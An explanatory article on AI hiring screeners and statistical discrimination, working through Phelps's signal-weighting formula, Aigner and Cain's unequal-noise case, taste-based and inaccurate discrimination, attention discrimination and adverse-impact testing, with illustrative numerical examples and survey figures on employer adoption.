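# AI hiring screeners and statistical discrimination

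## AI screeners and cheap prediction

An AI hiring screener is software that scores, ranks or rejects job applicants before, or instead of, a human reading their applications. Employers use screeners because they receive far more applications than their staff have time to read. At the large US company that Li, Raymond and Bergman studied in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), about 200 people applied for each opening, and human recruiters rejected 95% of them based on their résumés alone.

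Such limited evidence can lead to what economists call statistical discrimination, which means judging a person partly by the average of their group because evidence about that person is incomplete. For example, a recruiter who cannot tell much from a résumé might mark the applicant down because earlier hires from the same group tended to quit early. Software that predicts well might do the same to thousands of people at once without being instructed to, or it might extract so much information from each application that the group average stops mattering. The outcome depends a good deal on the type of screener and what its makers trained it to predict.

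### Three kinds of screener

Some screeners are statistical models trained on an employer's own records. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) reviewed the websites of 18 vendors and found that eight built assessments from data on a client's past and current employees.

Other screeners score applicants on games or tests. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) also lists questionnaires and recorded video interviews among the tools that employers use at this stage. One well-documented example is the vendor pymetrics, whose data Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics used the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles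 from its database as negative ones. The model therefore learned to distinguish a firm's current staff from other people who had played the games, which is related to, but different from, distinguishing good workers from bad ones. It gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications received that result.

The newest screeners are general-purpose language models. An employer or vendor gives the model a job description and a résumé and asks for a rating, a ranking or a yes-or-no answer.

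### One application, from résumé to rejection

Suppose someone applies to the company in Li and colleagues' data, which hires for consulting, financial analysis and data science. Software turns the applicant's résumé into features, the variables a model can work with. These include the type of degree, whether the subject was quantitative, whether the university ranks in the top 50, internships, past work at a Fortune 500 company, and whether the applicant came by referral. The software keeps the university's rank bracket but not its name. The main models that Li and colleagues built also used self-reported race, ethnicity and gender.

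The model also needs a training target, the recorded outcome it learns to predict. Li and colleagues chose whether an applicant, if interviewed, would receive and accept an offer. They had performance ratings for only a small number of workers, so they had to define a good applicant as one the company would hire. That outcome is known only for applicants who were interviewed. The company rejected 95% of the 88,666 applications before the interview, which left roughly 4,400 with a known result, and only about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

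Training then sets a weight for each feature so that the resulting scores fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Li and colleagues used logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of uninformative features to zero. With invented weights and only three features, such a model might look like this:

$$z = -3.5 + 0.6\,(\text{quantitative degree}) + 0.5\,(\text{internship}) + 1.2\,(\text{referral}), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

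An applicant with a quantitative degree and an internship but no referral has $z = -2.4$ and a score of about 0.08, which is an estimated 8% chance of being hired if interviewed. The same applicant with a referral scores about 0.23. The company then applies a threshold, which in Li and colleagues' framework represents the cost of an interview. If the threshold is 0.15, the company interviews the applicant with the referral and rejects the other, without anyone having read either résumé. The referral raises the score by the same amount whether it reflects ability or only acquaintance.

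Li and colleagues ran their models on archived applications, so the models did not cause anyone to be rejected. Many commercial screeners follow the same steps, though vendors seldom publish the details.

### How a language model differs

A language model reaches its score by another route. Its developer first trains a base model on an enormous body of text, and the training target is simply the next fragment of text. Further training on instructions and on people's preferences between answers produces a post-trained model, the kind that employers actually use. At no stage, usually, has anyone shown it which applicants turned out to be good hires. (A vendor can train a language model further on a client's hiring records, in which case it belongs with the record-trained screeners and merely reads better than they do.)

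A rating of 7 out of 10 from such a model is therefore not an estimate of anything the employer has recorded. It may still be sensible, since a great deal of text discusses jobs and what they demand. But the model's associations with a name, a college or a neighborhood come from general text and the developer's post-training, not from the employer's own experience. An employer whose past hires contradict a common stereotype cannot count on the model to reflect that.

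### What "cheap prediction" means

The idea of cheap prediction comes from *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), an essay by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb on the site Digitopoly. They reasoned from earlier digital technology, which lowered the cost of search and communication and led people to do more of both, and more of the activities that go with them. They argued that machine intelligence is a prediction technology, so its economic effects should start from a fall in the cost of prediction. In *Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) call this a "quality-adjusted drop in the price of prediction", which means that a more accurate forecast at the same price also counts as a price cut.

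Prediction here means estimating something unknown from data, such as an applicant's future performance. Employers used to limit the effort they spent on it. Li and colleagues cite a study of software-engineering recruitment in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé. Once a screener exists, scoring one more applicant costs the employer almost nothing, and the software can weigh every variable as fully for the last applicant as for the first.

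Screeners differ in what an employer needs to build one. The pymetrics method required 50 employees already in the role, while a prompted language model requires none. A firm that hires three people a year and has no records worth training on can therefore use a language model to make predictions about applicants.

### How many employers screen with AI

Most surveys measure AI use in recruiting as a whole, which includes writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews, so figures for screening alone are scarce. The best guide for the United States is a December 2025 survey by SHRM, the professional association for human resources staff. In it, 27% of respondents said their organizations used AI in recruiting, and 39% reported some use in human resources. The human resources figure was 60% for organizations with at least 5,000 employees and 33% for those with fewer than 100. SHRM surveyed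 its own research panel and did not weight the answers. Its report gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

A much larger survey suggests that even these numbers are too high for employers in general. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses about 117,000 responses to a Census Bureau survey of US businesses, which had a response rate of around 10%. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Firms that screen applicants with AI should be a subset of these, except that some probably do so without knowing it. Li and colleagues point out that job platforms such as LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter use machine learning to decide which applicants to recommend, including to small employers that never chose to buy a screener.

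German surveys come closer to measuring how many employers let AI screen applicants. The staffing company Randstad (2025) reports a third-quarter survey of 538 human resources managers, weighted by industry and firm size. Of the firms that used AI in recruiting, 33% had it analyze résumés or questionnaires and 31% had it preselect applicants. A 2025 Weizenbaum Institute survey, *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* ("Growing use of AI in the world of work"), found that 18% of establishments regularly used AI in human resources and another 7% were running pilots. Multiplying 18% by 31% suggests that about 6% of establishments let AI preselect applicants. This estimate is crude because it combines two different samples, and it may be too high because some establishments use AI in human resources but not in recruiting. Bitkom's *Jedes siebte Unternehmen schreibt Arbeitszeugnisse mit KI*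 (2026), a representative telephone survey of 602 German firms, did not cover screening, but it found rates between 12% and 16% for each of the uses it did cover, such as training and onboarding.

Other surveys report much higher rates of AI use. In a survey of 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring staff, Resume Genius (2026) found that 58% used AI to screen résumés. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions. Both companies sell résumé services, and both polled individuals, so an employer with many recruiters can be counted many times. Li and colleagues also cite a 2021 survey in which 94% of employers used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates, but that category is much broader and could include a simple check for a required degree.

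So a minority of employers, probably a small one, screen with AI. The share of applicants screened by AI must be larger, because big employers adopt AI more often and attract more applications. The average position in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications.

### Defaults, audits and adverse impact

Asking whether screeners discriminate "by default" means asking what happens when someone builds a screener to predict as well as possible without any constraint about groups, not what the typical product on the market does. According to Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it produced, so its scores don't show default behavior. Post-trained language models are harder to classify, because their developers may have trained them to avoid treating groups differently, and an employer who adds no constraint still inherits that one.

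Researchers have two main ways of measuring unequal treatment or unequal results, and the two measure different things. One is the correspondence audit, an experiment in which the researcher sends employers applications that match in credentials but differ in a group marker, usually the name, and counts the positive replies. The callback gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive reply, in percentage points. If 25% of applications under one set of names and 23% under another get a positive reply, the gap is two points. The largest such study that Bommasani and colleagues know of sent 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms. Anyone with access to a résumé screener can easily audit it this way by submitting the same résumé under two names, but with a game-based screener there is no name to change.

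Adverse impact is a legal yardstick, and it concerns the real applicants for a job with whatever differences they bring. Under US guidelines it requires two things. The group's selection rate must be less than four-fifths of the rate for the most selected group, and the difference must be statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues test significance with

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

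where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of applicants, and $\hat p$ the selection rate of both groups pooled. The size of $z$ must reach 1.96. Say a screener passes 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another. The ratio is 0.75 and $z$ is about 2.1, so this is adverse impact. With 24 of 40 and 18 of 40 the ratio is still 0.75, but $z$ is only about 1.3, and the same disparity no longer meets the standard.

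The two measures can easily give different results. A screener that never receives names or group labels will show no callback gap in an audit that varies only the name, but it can still have adverse impact if one group does worse on average on the features it uses. A screener that marks down certain names could still produce equal selection rates if applicants with those names have stronger credentials than everyone else.

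### Two effects of cheapness

AI screeners make it cheaper for employers to infer things about applicants from the groups they belong to. A recruiter reading résumés had impressions of how groups differ, drawn from a few dozen colleagues. A model trained on tens of thousands of applications can estimate those differences closely, and it can do so through permitted variables correlated with group membership, such as college or postcode. An employer that would never have paid for a study of group differences in how long people stay, for example, can now get the equivalent as a by-product of its screener.

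Cheaper prediction also lets employers gather more evidence about each applicant. Having staff watch every applicant work through a set of tasks, or mark a work sample from each, would have cost too much, so employers reserved these tests for the few who passed the résumé stage. Software can score them for everyone. The more accurately this evidence measures what an applicant can do, the less the employer needs to rely on the group average. The average would add nothing if the evidence were perfect, and would be all the employer had if there were none. Cheaper prediction can move hiring toward either extreme, depending largely on whether employers use it to mine the records they already hold or to learn something new about the applicant.

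## Statistical discrimination as economists define it

Most applicants fall between those two extremes, since the employer has some evidence about them but not enough. The standard account of what a rational employer does in that position comes from *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972), which considers employers who have no dislike of any group and only want to hire productive people. Phelps compared such an employer to a traveler in a strange town who makes it a rule never to dine at the hotel. The hotel would sometimes have served the better dinner, but the rule is sensible if the traveler believes the hotel is worse at least half the time and asking around about restaurants is too much trouble. Similarly, an employer who believes that one group is less qualified on average, and who finds it expensive to learn about individuals, has a reason to mark down everyone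 in the group.

Phelps did not claim that most discrimination works this way, and added that it is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical".

### Phelps's formula

Suppose that productivity in some group varies around a mean $m$, and that the employer gives every applicant a test. The score $s$ equals the applicant's true productivity $q$ plus noise $u$, which averages zero and has nothing to do with productivity. The employer wants a rule of the form $\hat q = a + bs$ that turns scores into estimates with the smallest average squared error. Least squares gives the slope $b$ as the covariance of $q$ and $s$ divided by the variance of $s$. Because the noise is independent of productivity, that covariance is simply the variance of productivity, and the slope is

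$$w = \frac{\text{productivity variance}}{\text{productivity variance} + \text{noise variance}}$$

The line must also pass through the group mean, because an applicant with an average score should get an average estimate. So the rule is $\hat q = m + w(s - m)$, which rearranges to

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{signal} + (1-w) \times \text{group mean}$$

When productivity and noise both follow normal distributions, as Phelps assumed, no curved rule does better than this straight line.

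The weight $w$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. The formula pulls every score part of the way toward the group mean. In a group that averages 100, it lowers a score of 110 because more people have a true productivity of 105 than 115, so the score more often comes from someone at 105 who scored too high than from someone at 115 who scored too low.

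Now take two groups, A with a mean of 100 and B with a mean of 90, and let both variances be 100, so that $w = 0.5$. One applicant from each group scores 110. The employer's estimates are

$$0.5 \times 110 + 0.5 \times 100 = 105 \quad \text{for A}, \qquad 0.5 \times 110 + 0.5 \times 90 = 100 \quad \text{for B}$$

If an applicant from group A and an applicant from group B have the same score, their estimates differ by $(1-w)$ times the difference in group means, where $w$ is the weight on the score. An applicant from B has to score 120 to get the estimate that an applicant from A gets with 110.

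A more accurate test narrows the gap between the two estimates, and a perfect test eliminates it. If the employer averages four independent tests of the original quality, the noise variance falls to 25 and $w$ rises to 0.8. The estimates become 108 and 106, so the gap is 2 instead of 5, and the applicant from B needs only 2.5 extra points to get the same estimate as the other applicant.

This is the basic reason to expect easier prediction to reduce statistical discrimination, but it depends on two conditions. The four tests must make independent errors, because four tests that all reward the same irrelevant skill are not much better than one. The employer must also have already been using the group means. Suppose it didn't know that A and B differed, and so had no gap. A screener trained on its records picks up the difference and opens a gap of 5. Better testing then reduces the gap to 2,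 which is still more than the employer started with. In the formula, easier inference about groups gives the employer $m$, while evidence about individuals that is easier to get raises $w$.

### When the test is noisier for one group

Even if two groups have the same average, the formula can treat their members differently. Phelps briefly mentioned that an employer might regard one group's scores as less reliable, and Aigner and Cain (1977) worked through the consequences in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*. If groups A and B both average 100 with a productivity variance of 100, but the noise variance is 100 for A and 300 for B, the weight on the score is 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. A score of 120 then leads to an estimate of 110 for an applicant from A and 105 for one from B. A score of 80 leads to estimates of 90 and 95. The employer gives less weight to scores from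 the noisier group, which hurts its strong applicants and helps its weak ones.

Phelps had mostly assumed the opposite, that true ability varies more among black applicants than among white ones, which makes a given test more informative about black applicants. Aigner and Cain found this assumption unappealing. They cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for black students, and earnings data in which black workers fell further behind white ones as schooling and experience rose. Phelps's assumption implies that the earnings gap should instead narrow and then reverse.

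Better evidence affects the two versions differently, so which one is right matters a good deal for AI screeners. The table applies the formula to four levels of noise, with productivity variance fixed at 100. In the last column, both groups average 100 and B's noise variance is three times A's.

| Noise variance (group A) | Weight on A's score | Gap when the means are 100 and 90 | Gap at a score of 120 when B's scores are noisier |
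|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.20 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

When the groups have unequal means, every improvement in the test narrows the gap. When the test is less precise for group B, improving it first widens the gap, because an employer with a very poor test ignores everyone's score, while an employer with a decent one starts to trust scores but trusts A's more. The gap closes only when the test is good for both groups. If the test improves only for group A, so that the noise variance falls to 25 for A but stays at 300 for B, the gap at a score of 120 grows from 5 points to 11. A vendor that develops and checks its test mainly on people from A could easily produce that result unintentionally.

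When employers revise their estimate of a group's average, the change has a larger effect on groups with noisier signals. The weight on the group mean is 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B in the example above, so a 10-point fall in both means lowers employers' estimates of A's members by 5 points and of B's members by 7.5. Mishra (2026), in *Degrees of Devaluation*, used this mechanism to explain changes in Indian graduates' pay after private colleges multiplied and a degree became a weaker guarantee of ability. The data cover 79,904 people in 91 districts between 1987 and 2011. In districts with average expansion, recent graduates earned roughly 9% less than comparable graduates where few colleges had opened. Graduates from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official categories for groups long excluded from higher education, lost about another 34%.

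Mishra does not claim to have isolated the cause, and the size of the difference is a reason for caution. A total loss of 43% is almost five times 9%. If the formula alone explained the difference, employers would have to put almost five times as much weight on the group mean for disadvantaged graduates as for other graduates. The weight cannot exceed 1, so it could be no more than about 0.2 for the others. Employers may have known the other graduates well enough to rely that little on the group mean, but it seems at least as likely that the two groups attended colleges of different quality.

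### What Aigner and Cain count as discrimination

Aigner and Cain concluded that neither case is economic discrimination between groups. They defined such discrimination as a group's average pay not corresponding to its average productivity. If employers set each worker's pay equal to their estimate of that worker's productivity, the two averages correspond in both cases, because the overestimates and underestimates within a group cancel out. Onuchic explains in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2023) that this holds for any distribution of productivity and any kind of signal, provided that pay rises linearly with the estimate.

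Aigner and Cain do not accept different pay for the same test score as proof of discrimination. An employer cares about the score only as a guide to productivity, and if group A really is more productive on average, they argue, equal pay for equal scores would discriminate against A. They also regard unequal pay for equally able members of the same group as unavoidable when information is imperfect. They attribute the difference in average productivity largely to discrimination before people reach the labor market, for example in schooling.

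In the first example, a worker from B whose true productivity is 110 gets an average estimate of 100, while an equally productive worker from A gets 105. Aigner and Cain called this kind of inequality "profoundly disturbing". Their one consolation was that it should decline as employers learn more, just as the formula predicts it would with better tests.

Aigner and Cain do accept different average pay for groups of equal average ability as discrimination, and they found two ways for unequal test precision to cause it. In the first, employers dislike risk and pay less for a worker they are unsure about. The variance that remains after the employer sees the score is the productivity variance times $(1-w)$, which is 50 for A and 75 for B. If the employer deducts a tenth of that from every wage (the fraction is invented), A's members earn 95 on average and B's earn 92.5. Aigner and Cain doubted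 that this explains much, because large firms can absorb the occasional bad hire, the employers least worried about risk would bid up B's wages, and a large discount would give someone a reason to develop a better test for B.

In the other, employers take only applicants from the top of the distribution. Aigner and Cain thought this fit college admissions better than the labor market, but it also describes a screener that rejects most of the people it scores. Suppose the employer in the equal-means example accepts everyone with an estimate of at least 110. Applicants from A need a score of 120 and applicants from B need 140. Although the two groups are equally able, about 7.9% of A and 2.3% of B are accepted, a ratio of 0.29, far below the four-fifths in the US guidelines on adverse impact. If better testing cuts both groups' noise variances to a quarter, the rates rise to 13.2% and 9.3%,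 and the ratio rises to 0.70, still short of four-fifths.

The formula discounts the bad scores of low-scoring members of B, but this doesn't help them because the employer rejects them anyway. The result would reverse at an employer that accepts most applicants, where having a bad score discounted helps.

Onuchic distinguishes individual-level discrimination, in which people with the same signal are treated differently, from group-level discrimination, in which equally able groups get different average outcomes. Patty and Penn (2022) use the individual-level sense in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* when they say an employer discriminates if it sets different score thresholds for men and women. Correspondence audits also test for individual-level discrimination. Adverse impact is closer to the group-level sense, but it can arise from a real difference in average ability,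 which Aigner and Cain would not count as discrimination by the employer.

### When reading takes time

All these models assume that the employer uses all the available evidence, but real recruiters may not read all of it. *Attention Discrimination* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2014; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2016) adds the effort of reading to Phelps's model. The employer first learns the applicant's group, perhaps from the name, then decides how carefully to read the application, and then accepts or rejects it. Since reading is worthwhile only if it might change the decision, the employer may read one group's applications more carefully even when both groups' applications are equally easy to understand.

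Suppose again that groups A and B have mean productivity of 100 and 90, each with a variance of 100, and that the employer wants only people above 115. Without reading any applications, it would reject everyone. Reading them in full would identify someone above 115 in about 6.7% of applications from A and 0.6% of those from B. The employer gains an average of about 0.29 points of productivity per application it reads from A and 0.02 per application from B. If reading an application costs the equivalent of 0.1 points, the employer reads applications from A and rejects those from B unread, including the few from people above 115.

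If reading an application costs 0.5 points, the employer reads none of them, and if it costs 0.01 points, the employer reads them all. Bartoš and colleagues point out that there is no attention discrimination when information is free or infinitely expensive. So as the cost of reading falls, attention discrimination can increase before it decreases.

The model also predicts that the pattern should reverse where most applicants succeed. If the bar were 75 instead of 115, the employer would accept everyone by default, and the figures for A and B would swap. B's applications would then be the ones worth reading, because they would be more likely to reveal a reason to reject the applicant. Bartoš and colleagues call such markets "lemon-dropping" and selective ones "cherry-picking". In both, the difference in attention hurts the group with the lower average.

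They tested this by sending fictitious applications with trackable links. In the Czech rental market, where landlords accepted most majority applicants, 41% of landlords opened the personal website of an applicant with a Roma or Asian name, compared with 33% for a Czech majority name. In the Czech job market, which was much more selective, 63% of employers opened the majority applicant's résumé and 47% opened the Asian applicant's. In Germany, where the link led to a fake server error, 31% of employers wrote back to ask an applicant with a German name for the résumé, compared with 19% for a Turkish name. The gap in clicking the link was smaller, at 81% to 75%. The wider gap at the step that took more effort fits the prediction that, when reading an application takes little effort to begin with, making it harder increases attention discrimination.

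In one result that does not fit, Czech employers opened Roma applicants' résumés as often as majority applicants' (66% of the time) but invited fewer Roma applicants to interview. The comparison between housing and jobs is also imperfect, because landlords and employers look for different things. The model's "quality" can include the decision-maker's own dislike of a group, so unequal reading of applications does not by itself show that a belief about productivity is the cause.

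The rental experiment also gives some direct support to Phelps. Landlords invited 78% of majority applicants and 41% of minority applicants to a viewing when the applicants gave only a name and an expression of interest. Adding a sentence that mentioned a steady job and a college degree raised the minority rate by about 15 percentage points and left the majority rate unchanged. This information about the individual closed about two-fifths of the gap, but a large gap of about 22 points remained.

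Software that scores every application in full should remove attention discrimination at the résumé stage. That discrimination could return later, when a manager with limited time decides which applicants on the screener's shortlist to look at closely.

People also pass up evidence that is nearly free. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025) paid evaluators to judge whether candidates had done well on a math and science test. The evaluators knew what share of the men and women in the pool had done well, and could buy up to five noisy signals about each candidate at 5 cents apiece. A rational evaluator would always have bought at least three. The median number bought was two, and in nearly a quarter of cases evaluators bought none. They made mistakes about 25% of the time, compared with 16% for evaluators who had to look at all five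 signals, and were especially likely to miss talented candidates from the weaker group. A screener that always uses the evidence it has would avoid this failure, but an employer could still decide not to pay for the evidence.

In theory, too, making evidence easier to obtain need not narrow the gap. The models of Phelps and of Aigner and Cain take workers' productivity as given. In another line of theory, which began with Kenneth Arrow, workers decide whether to acquire skills partly according to how employers will judge them, so an employer's low expectations can be self-fulfilling. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022) adds an employer who chooses what to find out when gathering information takes effort. This employer may rationally gather information that favors one of two initially identical groups. Members of the favored group then have a reason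 to invest in becoming productive, while members of the other are discouraged, and the employer overlooks them unless one does something outstanding. Under some conditions, the employer prefers this arrangement to any other. Onuchic reports that, in this model, the skill gap between the groups may grow as attention takes less effort.

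## Telling it apart from prejudice and mistaken belief

Phelps's employers would hire anyone they expected to be productive enough. Earlier, in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), the economist Gary Becker had assumed that workers from two groups are equally productive and that employers know this, but that some employers dislike employing one of the groups. Economists call the result taste-based discrimination. In a correspondence audit, both kinds of employer can produce the same callback gap, and so can an employer who is wrong about a group. The cause of the gap matters because a better screener should affect these employers quite differently.

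### Prejudice as a cost

Becker treated dislike as a cost. Charles and Guryan (2007), in *Prejudice and The Economics of Discrimination*, write an employer's satisfaction as

$$V = \text{profit} - d \times (\text{number of workers employed from group B})$$

where $d$ is the dislike expressed in money. The employer acts as if each worker from B cost their wage plus $d$, so it hires from B only if B's wage is at least $d$ lower than A's. Otherwise it pays more for the same work and gives up profit to avoid B.

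Suppose ten employers of equal size have dislikes of hiring from group B worth 0, 1, 2, up to 9 dollars an hour, and 30% of workers belong to B. The three least prejudiced employers have enough jobs for everyone in B. The wage gap must be at least 2 dollars, or the employer with a dislike of 2 would prefer workers from A. It can't exceed 3 dollars, or the employer with a dislike of 3 would want workers from B as well. So B's members earn 2 to 3 dollars an hour less than A's, although the average dislike is 4.50. If the most prejudiced employer became twice as prejudiced, wages would stay the same, because nobody from B works there.

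In this model, employers who hire from B get the same work for lower wages. They should earn more, expand, and compete for B's members until the wage gap disappears. Kenneth Arrow remarked that the model "predicts the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain".

Economists have several answers to this argument. Onuchic describes a model in which finding a job takes time. If some employers refuse to hire from group B, its members expect a long search and accept lower offers, so even unprejudiced employers can pay them less. Charles and Guryan point out that the usual argument also assumes people lose their prejudice when they change roles in the labor market. They show that without this assumption, the wage gap can persist under full competition.

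*Prejudice and Wages* (Charles and Guryan, 2008) tested Becker's predictions on US states. Black workers' wages were lower relative to white workers' in states where the least prejudiced white people were more prejudiced than their counterparts elsewhere, while the views of the most prejudiced made no difference. The paper estimated that prejudice explains about a quarter of the racial wage gap. It tried to control for differences in skill, but states with more prejudice could still differ from others in ways the data miss.

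Competition rewards accurate statistical discrimination, because an employer that uses a true group average hires better than one that ignores it. Prejudice and false beliefs both cost employers money, but an employer that avoids a group because of a false belief may never hire enough of its members to discover the mistake.

### One gap, three explanations

In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) use the title phrase for unequal treatment based on false beliefs about a group. The beliefs might be about the group's average, its spread, or how reliable its signals are. They could come from a stereotype or from ignorance, as when an employer doesn't know that only the strongest members of some group apply. Economists have mostly ignored this possibility. Of 105 empirical papers on discrimination that Bohren and colleagues found in ten leading journals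 from 1990 to 2018, 49 tested whether the discrimination was taste-based or statistical, and only 7 tested whether beliefs were accurate.

Statistical discrimination is hard to tell apart from prejudice and mistaken belief because employers can make identical decisions for different reasons. Suppose an employer uses the test from Phelps's formula that gets a weight of 0.5, and usually hires applicants with an estimated productivity of at least 105. Group A averages 100, so its applicants need a score of 110. If applicants from group B need 120, the employer may know that B averages 90, or may believe this when B really averages 100. It may also know that B averages 100 but require 5 extra points of estimated productivity out of prejudice.

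If an auditor sends each of these employers two applicants with a score of 115, every employer calls back the one from A and rejects the one from B. An employer with a mixture of reasons could do the same, such as a belief that B averages 95 combined with a dislike worth 2.5 points. Bohren and colleagues prove that any given level of discrimination can result from a continuous range of such combinations. A larger audit would measure the gap more precisely but would not identify its cause.

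### What the tests can separate

More data can rule out some of these explanations. The table shows what each employer would do with better tests, and how productive its weakest hire from B really is. For comparison, applicants from A need scores of 110, 106.25 and 105 at the three levels of testing. The weakest hire from A has an expected productivity of 105.

| Employer's reason | Score B needs, one test | Score B needs, average of four tests | Score B needs, perfect test | Expected productivity of weakest hire from B, one test |
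|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief that B averages 90 | 120 | 108.75 | 105 | 105 |
| False belief that B averages 90 | 120 | 108.75 | 105 | 110 |
| Dislike worth 5 points | 120 | 112.5 | 110 | 110 |

Giving an employer more information about applicants helps separate its dislike of a group from its beliefs about that group. An employer with a perfect test has no use for the group average, but it still has its dislike. Bohren and colleagues show that observing the same employer's decisions at two levels of information is enough to work out the size of the dislike. These observations don't show whether the belief is true or what it is about. An employer who thinks that both groups average 100 but that B's scores have three times the noise variance would also require scores of 120 and then 108.75 from B.

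The method also requires the extra information to be the same kind the employer already has, such as more results from the same test. If a researcher adds test scores to a résumé that lists only education, the employer may think education is more informative about applicants from A and tests are more informative about applicants from B. The change in the gap then reflects several beliefs at once, so the researcher can no longer isolate the dislike.

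If managers' dislike of a group persists despite better evidence, a more accurate screener can make it more harmful. Khan (2023), in *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?*, models decision-makers who see an unbiased prediction and then mark down one group by a fixed amount, either from dislike or from a false belief they are slow to revise. Suppose managers subtract 5 points from predictions for group B and hire anyone whose score is then at least 105. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10, about 58% of A applicants with a true productivity of 107 are hired, compared with 38% of equally productive B applicants. When the standard deviation falls to 5, the figures are 66% and 27%. These B applicants need a prediction of at least 110, so they are hired only if an error raises their prediction by at least 3 points, which happens less often as predictions improve. The gap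 eventually closes for applicants far enough above the bar, so the total effect depends on how many applicants are near it.

**Comparing outcomes** means checking how well an employer's hires performed. If the employer sets a higher standard for B, its weakest hires from B should perform better than its weakest hires from A. In the table, this happens under both dislike and false belief, so a researcher who assumes that employers have accurate beliefs will mistake a false belief for prejudice. The test can still rule out accurate statistical discrimination as the whole explanation, which is useful because people often use that explanation to defend unequal treatment.

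But researchers often have only the average outcome of each group's hires, which doesn't show how the employer treats applicants at the margin. The employer with the true belief requires an estimate of 105 from everyone, yet the average productivity of its hires is 109.2 for A and 107.5 for B, because more of A's members are far above that threshold. Someone comparing the averages would conclude that the employer favors B. If the employer disliked B and required 107 from its members, the averages would be 109.2 and 109.3, and the same person would not notice the dislike.

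Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, notes that comparing averages follows from profit maximization only under the strong assumption that the decision-maker observes nothing about people except their group. A screener records a score for everyone, so a researcher can more easily improve on that comparison by looking at people just above the cutoff. The researcher still needs a measure of performance that workplace prejudice has not distorted, and Bohren and colleagues cite studies in which prejudice had distorted the measure.

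**Asking about beliefs** is the most direct approach. Bohren and colleagues recruited 577 people online to act as employers, and each made wage offers to 20 workers who had answered 50 math questions. Workers in India received average offers of 32.9 cents and workers in the United States 30.7, although the Americans had scored slightly higher (37.0 against 36.4). On an outcome test, this would look like prejudice against Americans. But the employers expected the Indian workers to average 34.8 and the Americans 32.1, which more than explains the difference in pay.

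The researchers then told the employers the true averages, and the gap in later offers fell by half. If the employers' belief had been only an excuse for dislike, correcting it shouldn't have had this effect. But correcting a mistaken belief can also increase discrimination. Employers had underestimated men's lead on the test, and once they learned its size, the penalty for women grew from about 1.1 cents to 1.7.

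People may also invent beliefs to justify what they have already done. Paying for accurate answers made almost no difference in this experiment, which is reassuring, but the researchers asked only about averages, and a real recruiter would have reasons to be less frank. Language models are much easier to question. For example, *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) has ten models play a game in which they receive reports from people described in various ways. It records separately whether a model discards a report and how reliable it rates the reporter. If a model discarded one group's reports more often while rating them equally reliable, that would look rather like taste-based discrimination. However, the rating is also an output, and may not be what drives the decision.

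### Taste in a model that wants nothing

Becker measured a taste by what the employer would give up to indulge it. A screener gives up nothing and enjoys nothing, so in this sense it can't have tastes. One could describe its scores as if they included a penalty for B, much as Becker's employer acts as if B's wages were higher, but a false belief could fit the scores equally well. It seems more useful to look for the people whose tastes or beliefs produced the gap, and to ask what would remove it.

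A model can accurately predict the callbacks of managers who dislike B and still undervalue B's members as workers. If these managers want 5 extra points from B, the model learns to require 120 from B and 110 from A. The managers are prejudiced, but an employer that reads the scores as estimates of productivity is acting on a false belief, and may keep doing so after the managers have left. The firm then gives up profit without anyone getting the satisfaction for which Becker's employer gives it up. The remedy is a better training target. Kasy cites a similar case in health care, where an algorithm that used costs to stand in for health gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients.

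A model that predicts sales to prejudiced customers is harder to fix. In *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) considered customers and fellow workers far more important sources of discrimination than employers, and saw no reason for competition to remove it unless there were enough efficient segregated firms and markets. An employer with no dislike of group B loses money by ignoring what customers want. Using group membership to predict an applicant's sales is then accurate statistical discrimination, but the customers' prejudice causes the difference in sales. Evidence about individuals closes a gap between groups only if the gap comes from uncertainty about those individuals. If the employer gave every applicant a long trial and measured their sales perfectly, it would no longer need to infer anything from the group, but applicants from B would still sell less and lose out.

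When a model overstates a real difference, the gap is partly accurate. If B averages 95 but the model assumes 90, applicants from B need 120 instead of the 115 a correct model would require. Half of the 10-point difference from A's requirement is accurate statistical discrimination and half is inaccurate. Better data about the groups would remove only the inaccurate half. Bohren and colleagues explain that people often make this mistake by exaggerating whatever most distinguishes a group. For example, someone may believe that most Floridians are old because Florida has more old people than other states.

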